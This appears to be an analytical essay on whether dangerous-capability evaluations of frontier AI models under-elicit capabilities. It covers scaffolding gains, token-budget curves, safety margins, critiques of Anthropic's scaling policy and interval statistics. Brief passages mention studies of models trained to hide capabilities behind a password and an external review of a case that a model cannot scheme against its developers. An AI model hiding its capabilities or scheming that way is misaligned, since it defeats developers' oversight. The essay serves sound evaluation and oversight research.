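Two of the three gains would raise the first model's 38% score above the threshold, but none would raise the second model's 15% score that far. A critic with a better scaffold therefore has a serious case against the first result and a weak one against the second.

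The 43% in the last row is only 7 points below the threshold. With 100 tasks and a standard error of about five points, that score would not clearly show that the model is below it. The reported 15% is safe to rely on only if 28 points is close to the most that scaffolding can add, and some gains have been larger. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow the model several attempts. GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's buffer overflow tests rose even more, from 0.05 to 1.00.

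Meta's score of 0.05 reflected lucky guesses about input length more than skill at finding vulnerabilities, so it was a poor measure of how far the model was from having that skill. A model could get half marks on a task by giving an input whose length fell within a particular four-byte range. When Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt, they found that every success earned only half marks in this way, and that the GPT models did better than Gemini because their answers varied more in length.

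A low score is therefore good evidence that a model is far from the threshold only if the test let the model work in a normal way. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that a developer whose model is far from a dangerous ability can use a strictly easier version of the test, which would give an earlier warning. A model that fails easy tasks with good tools is probably a long way from the threshold, but one that scores near zero on hard tasks without tools may be closer.

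### Why a gain on one test cannot be added to another

The table above adds gains from GAIA and SWE-bench Verified to a score on an invented test. This gives a sense of scale but can't predict a particular model's score, because the gain depends on the tasks. On GAIA's easier questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83% in the plain ReAct loop, which was its best scaffold there, so adding the 28-point gain from the harder questions would predict a score of 111%.

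The gain also depends on the model. On the harder questions, planner-actor-rater clearly beat ReAct for all three Anthropic models once Starace excluded the lost runs. For Gemini and GPT-5.5, its advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. Even an informed guess about where a scaffold will help can be wrong. Starace had predicted that planning first would help most on questions with attached documents, but only one of ten combinations of model and difficulty supported this, and that result disappeared once the lost runs were excluded. Only 16 questions had attached documents, so the prediction could still hold on a larger set.

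Percentage points are also an awkward unit because a score can't go above 100%. Opus's rise from 56% to 84% multiplied its odds of success by about four, from 1.27 to 5.25. Multiplying the odds by the same factor would raise a score of 15% to 42%. It would raise a score of 38% to 72%, whereas adding 28 points would raise it to 66%, but neither calculation can replace an experiment.

An average score can also hide which tasks a scaffold makes possible. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involve reproducing published research results. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of them in each of two scaffolds, so switching between them gave no average gain. But the outcomes differed on 12 tasks, and for every task, at least one of the three scaffolds tested with that model succeeded. Nobody could always pick the right scaffold in advance, and some of the differences are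 probably due to chance. Still, if a threat depends on a few critical tasks, the average gain on another benchmark is a poor guide to whether outsiders can do them.

A large gain on other tasks is a good reason to ask for a new test, but a critic needs results from the developer's own tasks or a close substitute to claim that the model would pass 50%.

### Anthropic's defence in 2024

Anthropic has defended imperfect tests on the grounds that its models were far from its thresholds. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) reviewed the company's first year under the policy and reported that some tests had left out standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought these techniques might have produced "slightly better" performance, but that its models were still "sufficiently far from the thresholds".

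*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disputes the company's statement that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It quotes Anthropic's earlier report on Claude 3 Opus, in which the company expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. That report also described the prompting and scaffolding as "likely far from optimal", especially in tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

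An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough below the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low even with better elicitation. The critic had already said the same about that risk, so the two agreed that the models were below the thresholds and that the tests had missed a good deal of their capability, although the company's announcement had used the word "slightly".

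The employee's defence is the right kind of answer, because a large enough distance does make up for a weak test, but outsiders had little evidence of the distance. In the report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's teams had guessed that three more months of work on elicitation would give the model about a 30% chance of passing the company's "yellow line" for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help), and the same chance of passing at least one of the yellow lines on weapons. A yellow line is a score above which Anthropic could no longer rule out the dangerous ability. Anthropic intended these lines to be below the real thresholds, so passing one would not have meant that the model was dangerous.

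It was unclear how far below they were. The line for autonomy was success on at least half of five tasks, and a commenter on the post noted that these tasks seemed to be in the same range of difficulty as the threshold itself. If so, a model exactly at the threshold, with a 50% chance on each task, would solve two or fewer of the five half the time ((1 + 5 + 10)/32 = 0.5). Anthropic made the line easier to cross by counting a task as solved after one success in ten attempts, but five tasks are too few to measure the distance well.

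The employee's conclusion was probably right. The same defence would not have worked for Claude Opus 4.5, which was two tasks short of passing one of Anthropic's checkpoints.

### Did the scaffold exist when the developer decided?

Suppose the developer in the invented case releases its model on 1 March. Outsiders later reach 53% with one of these scaffolds:

- **A planner and checker that has been public since January.** The developer could have used it, so the evaluation was inadequate unless the developer had a good reason to leave it out.
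- **A scaffold that someone publishes in April by adapting a January design for an older model.** The developer couldn't have run it, but should have expected something like it. The evaluation was inadequate if it left no room for such an improvement.
- **A scaffold that appears in September and uses a method nobody had described in March.** The original evaluation was sound, but its conclusion no longer holds, and the developer should test again.

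Foreseeability is the hardest of these to judge, because most improvements look obvious afterwards. A fair test is whether someone could have named the improvement from public sources at the time of the evaluation. More attempts, larger token budgets and compaction would all have passed this test in early 2026. Outsiders can also prepare scaffolds on older models, as Land did, so some improvement soon after release is foreseeable even if its design isn't. How much improvement to allow for is a question about safety margins.

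When a better scaffold appears after an evaluation, it is natural to rerun the test. Epoch AI did this after upgrading its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, and the models it re-tested scored significantly higher. The old results still accurately described performance under the old setup, but they were no longer good estimates of what the models could do.

Anthropic's first policy required new tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The company extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepts six months for the time being, but argues that it will be too long once models come closer to being dangerous. It also criticises the promise to check "routinely" whether a new assessment is due. If one check came five and a half months after the last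 assessment and the next came two months later, the full assessment would not start until seven and a half months. A fixed interval can also miss a scaffold that appears the week after a test, so a developer needs to respond to important new scaffolds as well as test on a schedule.

Retesting helps only if the developer can still act on the result. A developer can't withdraw open weights after release, so its decision to release them has to account for later scaffolds too.

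### Objections

Stronger outside scaffolding counts against an evaluation only if the relevant people can get it and it could raise the model's score to the threshold. A sound test on which the model scores 15% may therefore pass. Without these limits, no evaluation could ever pass, because someone can always build a better scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart also think that developers may be able to justify their elicitation when the danger is misuse, because they can give testers advantages that the public lacks, such as fine-tuning and models without safety training.

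They see no current way to justify it where the danger is a model acting on its own, because testers then have no human attacker to match and would have to find the limit of what the model can do. The objection is strong here. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises similar doubts about Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme (secretly work against its developers). The reviewers found it unclear what tools and accumulated context the deployed system might have. They also held that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes release. For such risks, a developer may have to stop relying on inability alone.

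Another objection, that a threshold concerns the model and a developer isn't responsible for what others build around it, depends on how the developer defined the threshold. Anthropic's October 2024 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain or use them. The company planned to assess this by asking what attackers could achieve with funding, full access to the model and up to a year, which is ample time to adapt an open-source scaffold.

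*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats the combined system as the thing to assess. It lists unresolved doubts about one argument for safety, including that scaffolding, tools and memory could add a capacity for stealth that the evaluated model lacked. It rates this doubt as high. The objection is stronger when the scaffold's author has supplied the dangerous knowledge and the model only follows instructions.

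A developer might also argue that weaker models would cross the threshold in the same scaffold, so its new model adds no danger. Outsiders can check this by running weaker models in that scaffold. Naptime, for example, barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on the buffer overflow tests. Glazunov and Brand explain that the model had to request source code, write a working script, run the target program and report the result, and that smaller models could not reliably do all of this in one attempt.

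If older models do cross the threshold, either the test is too easy to indicate danger or the developer misjudged the older models as well. Either way, the test no longer supports the claim that the new model is below the threshold. The older models' abilities may still affect which safeguards are worthwhile. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. But Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate, which is very different from reporting that the model is below the threshold.

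A benchmark score also does not measure harm directly. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed fixes written by models including GPT-5, and would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Glazunov and Brand's tasks were similarly artificial, because each program was certain to contain a bug, while much of real security research is finding where to look.

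This objection shows that a score of 53% doesn't prove a model dangerous, but it doesn't support the developer's claim either. A rule-out argument depends on the model failing the test, so once the model passes, the developer can no longer use that argument, and the model may or may not be dangerous. The developer can design a more realistic test, but it can't count the benchmark as evidence only when the model fails.

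Finally, the developer may reply that its deployed safeguards keep the ability out of reach. This can be a good reason to release a model, but the test supported a different claim, that the model was below the threshold. In 2025, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger safeguards because it was below the threshold for biological weapons. If a better scaffold had raised the model above that threshold, Anthropic could not have relied on safeguards it had decided were unnecessary.

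A developer can stop arguing that its model lacks the capability and rely openly on safeguards instead. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that many doubts that would defeat an argument from inability matter less when the case depends mainly on controls. The developer has to show that the safeguards work against people with good scaffolds. They have already failed if the researcher in the invented case got her 53% from the public version, on tasks as dangerous as those the threshold is about. If she used a helpful-only model, working safeguards could keep the public from getting the same result.

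## How can a developer allow for scaffolding it does not have?

A developer can't run a scaffold that nobody has built yet or that an outsider keeps private, but it can estimate how much such a scaffold might add to the model's score and require the measured score to be at least that far below the threshold. The estimate can come from the model's failures, its scores at different token budgets, past gains from better scaffolding, or training the model on similar tasks. None of these methods gives a firm upper bound by itself, so a careful developer will use several and still add a safety margin.

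### Sorting the failures

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines were meant to help a tester estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work first. The tester improves the agent on one set of tasks (the development set) and takes the final score from another (the test set). The agent gets basic fine-tuning and the best scaffolding and tools available. The tester then reads the failed runs and sorts the failures.

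- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the agent refuses, or submits its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left. The tester corrects these even on the test set, by fixing the problem and running the task again, by patching the run and continuing, or simply by counting it as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The tester tries to remove them on the development set, but any that remain on the test set count as failures.
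- **Trade-offs** have an easy fix that could do harm on other tasks. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less will make more mistakes. The tester can correct these like spurious failures, or fix them on the development set and accept what remains.

A developer can estimate how a model would score with a scaffold that nobody has built by counting spurious failures as successes. In the invented case, the model failed 62 of 100 tasks. If 15 of those failures were refusals, formatting errors and early submissions, the corrected score would be 53%, which is above the threshold. This may be an overestimate, because some of those runs might have failed later for another reason, but overestimating is the safer error when a developer is trying to rule out that the model exceeds the threshold.

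Sorting failures this way depends on which fixes the tester can imagine. METR counted difficulty fitting the important information from a long task into the context window as a real failure, but two years later many scaffolds handled this through compaction. METR recognised that a better scaffold might remove some real failures but take a lot of labour to build. Its procedure therefore allows for improvements that take little work much better than for those that take a lot. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

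Reviewing failed runs also takes a lot of work. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records of test runs and found problems including refusals and faults in tool use. METR wanted a written explanation for every failed run, so that an outside reviewer could check how the tester had classified it.

### Tuning on one set of tasks, scoring on another

AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist for finding a better scaffold and measuring what it adds. Researchers who follow it establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and try standard prompting methods. They report negative as well as positive results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

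A scaffold tuned on the same tasks that produce the final score can look better than it is. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. The guidance mainly covers tests simpler than agent evaluations, but it says many of its practices apply to agents too.

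This split makes the final score less precise. If the developer in the invented case keeps only 22 of its 100 tasks for the final test, the standard error of a score near 40% rises from about 5 points to about 10. A 12-point gap to the threshold is then only slightly more than one standard error. Dividing the existing tasks better would not be enough, so the developer needs more of them.

Overfitting can also make a score too low, because a scaffold tuned to quirks of the development tasks may do worse on new ones. If METR's testers suspected this, they were supposed to also try an agent less closely tuned to those tasks.

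### Plotting the score against the token budget

A budget curve shows the share of tasks a model has solved within a given number of tokens. The tester can run every attempt up to the largest budget, record when the model first succeeds, and read the scores for smaller budgets from the same runs.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew such curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The researchers, most of them at AISI, used a simple ReAct scaffold with compaction and let the models submit repeatedly. To judge whether a curve was still rising, they compared the score *y* at the largest budget *B* with the score at half that budget:

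*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result, *g*, is how many percentage points the model would gain from ten times as many tokens if the curve kept its slope. McFadyen and colleagues called the remaining growth weak when *g* was below 1.

Suppose the invented model scored 35% at 5 million tokens and 38% at 10 million. Then *g* is 3/0.301, or about 10 points. At that rate, gaining the 12 points needed to reach 50% would take about 16 times the budget (10^1.2), or 160 million tokens. At the prices assumed earlier, one attempt at that budget would cost about $300. The developer then couldn't claim that the model stays below 50% for anyone willing to spend that much, even if they used only the plain loop.

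If a model's score is still rising with budget when the test ends, it is only a lower bound for that scaffold, and how much further it would rise can only be estimated by extrapolating. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. All four systems kept improving, but their rate of improvement peaked and then declined. The paper used a relative rating, not the share of tasks solved, so percentage scores may not follow the same pattern. If they do, a straight line extended from after the rate peaks will overstate later gains, while one extended from before then may understate them.

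The curves also differ greatly between benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, although McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. All ten models they examined on a set of 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so that budget was too small to show the models' limits in an area where developers set capability thresholds.

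Under the 1-point rule for weak growth, a single lucky attempt could decide whether the curve counts as flat. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one new success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.7 points, and two give 1.3. A developer that wants to rely on a plateau should therefore repeat the runs.

Developers can estimate the token budget a task needs from how long the task takes a person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that agents needed thousands of tokens for tasks that take a skilled human a minute and millions for tasks that take an hour. Work that takes a week needs billions. These estimates come from cybersecurity and software tasks and vary widely, but a test that stops at 10 million tokens provides little evidence about week-long work. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased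 the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

Cost is a weak excuse for leaving out such runs. With a 50-million-token limit, an attempt at one of AISI's hacking tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five attempts at each of 100 similar tasks would cost about $5,000. Billion-token attempts would be far more expensive, and AISI is still working on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs.

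### What a flat curve can miss

A flat curve shows that extra tokens no longer help with one scaffold, but the same model may keep improving with another. McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak growth in their tests doesn't rule out larger gains with other scaffolds or tools. According to AISI, many older models stopped improving early because they lost track of their progress, recovered badly from failures, or planned poorly over long tasks. A good scaffold can help with all three problems.

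*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), a study of agents that train other models, found a similar limit. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics test, about 14 million additional tokens produced one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agent used the extra tokens to refine its initial approach and did not find a better strategy. An outsider whose scaffold supplies a better strategy could raise the curve where the developer thought it had levelled off. Developers should therefore draw curves for several different scaffolds and use the highest score at each budget.

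A developer can also test the abilities that scaffolds build on, such as self-correction. McFadyen and colleagues ran their five main benchmarks under two conditions. In one, the model wasn't told whether its submissions were correct, and in the other, it was told after each one and could try again, as if the scaffold had a perfect checker. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 with it. The difference of about 16 points is a rough estimate of how much more an excellent outside checker could add.

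The estimate is probably too high, since a model that is told when it is wrong can sometimes reach the answer by guessing repeatedly. It also covers only checking. A developer could test planning in the same way by giving the model an expert's plan, and memory by giving it complete notes. If the model still failed with all this help, that would be better evidence of a real limit than failure in a plain loop.

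### Forecasting from past gains

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. The weak forecast uses results from 17 models tested in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per attempt. The strong forecast uses the best published scores. The 33% and 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, mentioned earlier, come from this comparison.

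To forecast later models' scores, they fitted a straight line between release date and a rating based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, then an S-shaped curve between that rating and the benchmark score. The forecast for January 2026 was 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the forecasts were 55% and 66%.

Pimpale and colleagues thought the smaller gap on Cybench probably reflected how little effort anyone had put into scaffolds for that test. A small known gap may therefore only mean that few people have tried to widen it. This is a serious problem for forecasts about dangerous tasks, because people who build good scaffolds for them may have reason not to publish the results.

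Gaps can also change quickly between generations of models. The forecast implied a difference of 33 points on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026. Later that year, Liu and Han found a gap of only about 2 points for Opus 5.5, on a benchmark with few unsolved tasks left. A margin based on the forecast would have been far too large for Opus 5.5 on that benchmark, though a harder test could require a margin much larger than 2 points.

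*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes compute-equivalent gain as a unit for comparing improvements across different tests. It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same rise in score. If a model trained with compute *C* does as well with a scaffold as a model trained with *C′* does without it, the scaffold's gain is *C′*/*C*.

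In one example from Davidson and colleagues, using 200 times as much training compute raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 20 points. Training an automatic checker on the individual steps of solutions, not just the final answers, raised it by 8 points. If accuracy increases steadily with the logarithm of compute, the better checker was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. Most of the improvements they surveyed were equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20. One agent scaffold was equivalent to a factor of more than 10 on a short programming test but cost about 80 times as much to run.

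A developer can turn such factors into a safety margin if it knows how its test scores rise with training compute. Suppose that multiplying compute by 10 adds 20 points. A scaffold equivalent to multiplying compute by 5 would then add 14 points (20 × log₁₀ 5), and one equivalent to multiplying it by 20 would add 26. The invented model's score would rise to 52% or 64%.

The calculation is less exact than it looks. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the published results they relied on may come from benchmarks where each method does unusually well. Their formula gave one combination of methods a gain of more than a million, and they thought some of these estimates were implausibly high. The measure is also meaningless when no amount of training would let a model do the task without a scaffold, which is often the case with agents. It is therefore least useful for long agent tasks,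 where allowing for scaffolding matters most.

### Fine-tuning and red teams as stand-ins

Scaffolds get a model to plan, use tools and check its work, and fine-tuning can teach some of the same behaviors directly. A developer can therefore allow for outside scaffolds without guessing what they look like, by training a helpful-only model on tasks like the dangerous one. If the model still fails, outsiders with only prompts and code are less likely to succeed.

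*The Elicitation Game* (2025) provides some evidence for this approach. The researchers trained models to reveal their capabilities only when given a password, then tried to recover those capabilities without it, and fine-tuning worked best. METR had suggested using such models to check a tester's whole procedure, since good elicitation should recover the full score without the password.

But these experiments recover abilities that someone deliberately hid and had already measured, so they can't show that fine-tuning would uncover an ability nobody has seen. The method also needs good training examples close to the dangerous task, which are scarce for something like making a biological weapon. If the examples are human demonstrations, the model may learn to work like a person when another method would suit it better. Training also can't replace missing information or tools. A model whose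 scaffold deletes its notes after every move still has to work without them, so the developer should run the fine-tuned model in its best scaffold.

A developer can also use a red team, a group of testers who take the part of attackers. Its result is a reasonable upper bound on what human attackers could get from the model under three conditions:

- The red team has at least as much skill, time and computing power as the attackers, and can use every published method they can use.
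- The developer repeats the exercise when new methods appear.
- The attackers are few enough for one team to represent them.

A dozen good engineers working for two months would probably build better scaffolding than a criminal group with two programmers. But they could not match everyone who downloads an open-weight model, because thousands of people would try different ideas, share what worked and keep improving the scaffolding for years. With a closed model, the developer can at least test again and tighten access.

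Many tests don't meet the condition about time. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study, and less for the others. The outside scaffold for o1 took about two months. METR treats its results as lower bounds, which is right given that effort, but a claim that rules out a capability needs an upper bound.

### Letting other people try

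In its guidelines, METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. It doesn't ask for proof that no such way exists, because a team that tried 100 strategies might find a large improvement within a week. METR recommends checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try to beat the score.

A public contest would extend this to anyone who wanted to enter. The developer could offer a prize for the best scaffold on harmless tasks that need similar skills to the dangerous ones. ARC Prize's leaderboard already attracts scaffolds for puzzles, including Land's system. To get results before release, the developer could run the contest on its previous model and then try the winning scaffolds on the new one.

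Publishing a contest's winning entries would give attackers better scaffolds too. The developer could keep the entries private, but then fewer people might take part, and a company or criminal group with a valuable private scaffold would have little reason to enter. A contest can therefore show that a higher score is possible, but it can't rule one out if the entries are poor.

External evaluators are a more discreet option. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. Outside testing helps most when the evaluator uses different methods from the developer's and tests the version that the developer will release. An evaluator that runs a simple loop much like the developer's will probably miss the same capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their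 methods simple and describe their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

After release, a developer can learn from what its users build. AISI has analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to find out what tasks agents do. A developer can also look for customers' agents that complete much longer or harder work than the model did in testing. This works badly for open-weight models, and it can reveal a dangerous scaffold only after someone has started using it.

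AISI considers repeated evaluations essential for tracking capabilities over time. Apart from any legal duty to update a risk report, a developer should decide before release what would make it retest the model. One sensible trigger is a public scaffold that beats the developer's own by, say, 10 points on a standing set of tasks. Another is a large fall in token prices, because more people can then afford bigger budgets even if no scaffold or model has changed.

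### Choosing a safety margin

METR's guidelines mention a safety margin but give no figure. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin at a lower capability level than the one currently considered dangerous. A developer still has to decide how large the buffer should be.

A developer can add separate allowances to the measured score. Suppose a smaller model scores 20% on the invented test with the best public scaffold and 10 million tokens. Its score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in the token budget, so a budget of 50 million tokens would add about 7 points. For later scaffolds, the developer allows 16 points, the difference between OpenAI's score for o1 and the score outsiders reported soon afterwards. Two standard errors add another 8 points. The total is 51%, just over the threshold.

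But the outside score for o1 already included extra compute, so the allowance for a larger budget partly counts the same gain twice. Without that allowance, the total is 44%. A developer could defend either figure, and should publish the calculation to show which gains it counted. In the original hypothetical case, the measured score of 38% is too high for either method to support a rule-out claim.

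An allowance based on another model may be badly wrong, since Starace found very different gaps for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Older models are a particularly poor guide to the effect of larger token budgets, because AISI found that newer models gain more from them. The developer should measure the gap on the model it plans to release, using several scaffolds, and use figures from other models as a check.

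A developer can also keep a record of how well its margins have worked. METR proposed comparing projected performance with what agents later achieved. For each earlier model, the developer could compare its own score at release with the best score anyone got over the following year. The largest difference would be a better starting point for the margin than the average, since one large underestimate is enough to make a claim that a model is below the threshold false. A company with only a few past models would still have little evidence, and the record would omit dangerous scaffolds that nobody published.

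In practice, a test can leave no margin for gains from a better scaffold, as the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 shows. Anthropic's elicitation partly resembled what METR advises, but the model's score on the research tasks was already at the threshold.

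## How can a concerned party show that stronger scaffolding is accessible?

A concerned party can show this most convincingly by repeating the developer's test on the same version of the model, using a scaffold that others can get, and having an independent team reproduce the result. Few outsiders can do all of this, because they usually lack the test tasks or the right version of the model. They can still produce weaker evidence that gives the developer good reason to test again.

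### Evidence from weak to strong

| Evidence | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| Someone advertises a better scaffold | Asking the developer whether it tried that scaffold |
| The scaffold beats the developer's reported setup on another model | Trying it on this model |
| It beats that setup on this model, on a similar test | Asking the developer to repeat its own test |
| It takes this model past the threshold on the same test, and an independent team gets the same result | Concluding that the developer's test no longer supports its rule-out claim |

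An advertisement is weak evidence because the seller chooses the tasks, the budget and which runs to report. The vendor's claim of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 belongs in the first row until someone else reproduces it.

A critic can often find published results only for other models, because research lags behind new releases. Starace cites an audit of 4,766 papers, in which the typical paper tested models well behind the best available at the time. But Starace's own results showed that the gain from scaffolding on one model is a poor guide to the gain on another.

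Testing the right model on a similar test removes that doubt, but the tasks may differ from the developer's in ways that affect the score. The critic can reduce this second doubt by also running the plain loop on the substitute test. If the model scores 37% on it and the developer reported 38% on the original, the two tests are about equally hard for this model, though they may still need different skills.

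Independent replication protects against mistakes and selective reporting, and it also provides evidence about whether third parties can access the scaffold. A second team that gets the scaffold working in three days from public instructions shows that outsiders can obtain it. If the team needs the inventor's help every day, the scaffold is less accessible than it looked.

### Repeating the developer's test

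To turn her 53% result into a proper demonstration, the researcher in the invented case should first write down which scaffold she will test, how many attempts she will make and what will count as success.

She then keeps the model version fixed, because a provider can switch to a new model under the same product name. Starace used dated versions where providers offered them, and warned that the preview version of Gemini could not be fixed this way. She must also keep the reasoning setting the same.

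Next, she reproduces the developer's baseline. If her plain loop scores 48% instead of the reported 38%, something other than the scaffold has changed, such as the token budget or a repaired task. If the stronger scaffold later scores 58%, the gain would be 10 points, not 20. If the developer hasn't described its scaffold, she has to use a plausible public substitute and tell readers so.

After that she changes only the scaffold. The tools are part of it, so she may change them too, but then she can't tell whether the tools or the control loop produced the gain. To separate the scaffold's effect from the budget's, she should run both scaffolds at the developer's budget and again at a larger one. If the plain loop also reaches 58% at the larger budget, the developer still understated the model's capabilities, but the scaffold isn't the reason.

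A concerned party also needs a rule for rerunning crashed attempts. Starace's software reran attempts that ended in a technical error but never those that ended in a wrong answer. Without such a rule, a researcher could keep rerunning failures until some succeeded.

A concerned party's final score should come from tasks she did not use to tune the scaffold. Suppose she tries 20 scaffolds that all have a true success rate of 50%, and their scores vary independently with a standard error of 5 points. The best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, through luck alone. Starace planned a final run on GAIA questions with secret answers but didn't carry it out, and the answers to the questions in the study are public.

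METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* indicates how much work it takes to test a scaffold. METR's staff tune the scaffold on separate tasks, then run six attempts at each test task, about 1,000 attempts in all. The attempts could in theory finish in a day, but with breakdowns and the review of suspicious runs, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. An outsider without METR's experience would probably need longer.

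### Recording cost, skill and hours

A higher score shows that the scaffold is stronger. To show that it is accessible, the researcher also has to record what it took to get it, keeping three costs apart:

- **Building the scaffold** took her two weeks. This should include the designs that failed.
- **Proving that it works** is expensive. At up to $40 an attempt, running two scaffolds once each on 300 tasks could cost $24,000.
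- **Using it** may cost very little. If the code is public, someone else might need an afternoon to install it and $40 for an attempt.

The $24,000 doesn't show whether misuse actors can afford the scaffold, because they don't have to prove anything. If the concerned party publishes the code, the two weeks no longer matter much either. Starace calculated costs from token counts and list prices, which can differ from what the provider charges, so the bills are worth keeping.

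The skill needed to use a scaffold is harder to record than the money needed, and a description such as "basic programming knowledge" is easy to dispute. A concerned party could offer more convincing evidence by asking a programmer who has never built an agent to install the scaffold from the public instructions, then reporting how long this took and what help the programmer needed.

Finally, the concerned party should publish the logs, or give them to someone trustworthy if publishing them would be dangerous. Starace set a good standard by committing to release the code, the settings, the list of questions and a log of every attempt. Others can use these to check whether the successes were real.

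### Is 58 out of 100 above 50%?

Suppose the researcher improves her scaffold and it now solves 58 of the 100 tasks. If those tasks stand in for a wider class of similar tasks, the true success rate on the whole class could be higher or lower than 58%. A Wilson interval estimates the range:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of tasks solved, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 58 of 100 tasks, the formula gives (0.599 ± 0.099)/1.038, or about 48% to 67%. This range includes 50%, so the result doesn't exclude a true rate at or below the threshold. If she solves 174 of 300 tasks, the share is still 58%, but the interval narrows to (0.586 ± 0.056)/1.013, or about 52% to 63%, which is entirely above the threshold.

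The number of tasks she needs depends on how far her score is above the threshold. About 150 tasks would be enough for a score of 58%, but her earlier score of 53% would need about 1,070. Trying to prove that a score is just above the threshold may therefore be a poor use of money, and improving the scaffold further could be cheaper than running that many more tasks.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson intervals because the simpler textbook formula's intervals are too narrow on small tests. In their simulations with 100 tasks, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The two formulas give nearly the same answer when a model solves 58 of 100 tasks, but they differ a lot when it solves almost none or almost all of them.

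A result can still be useful evidence when its interval includes 50%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. By that method, 58 successes in 100 attempts give about a 94% probability that the true rate is above 50%, and 53 give about 72%. An interval that reaches down to 48% is therefore weak support for a developer's public claim that its model is below the threshold.

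Three attempts at each of 100 tasks give less information than one attempt at each of 300 tasks, because a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tested models on games, found that intervals allowing for such repetition were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals. The problem is smaller with three attempts per task. At worst, the repeats add no information and the interval is the one for 100 tasks, 48% to 67%. Starace accounted for repeated attempts by recalculating each score 5,000 times from randomly drawn questions, keeping all the attempts at a question together.

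Repeated attempts do help if the threshold refers only to these 100 tasks, because variation between runs is then the only source of error. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a third of the 100 tasks each have a 50% chance of success and the outcomes of the others are certain, one full run has a standard error of about 3 points, and the average of six runs has one of about 1 point. An average of 58% would then be clearly above 50%. Whether the researcher needs more tasks or just more runs can therefore depend on how the threshold is worded.

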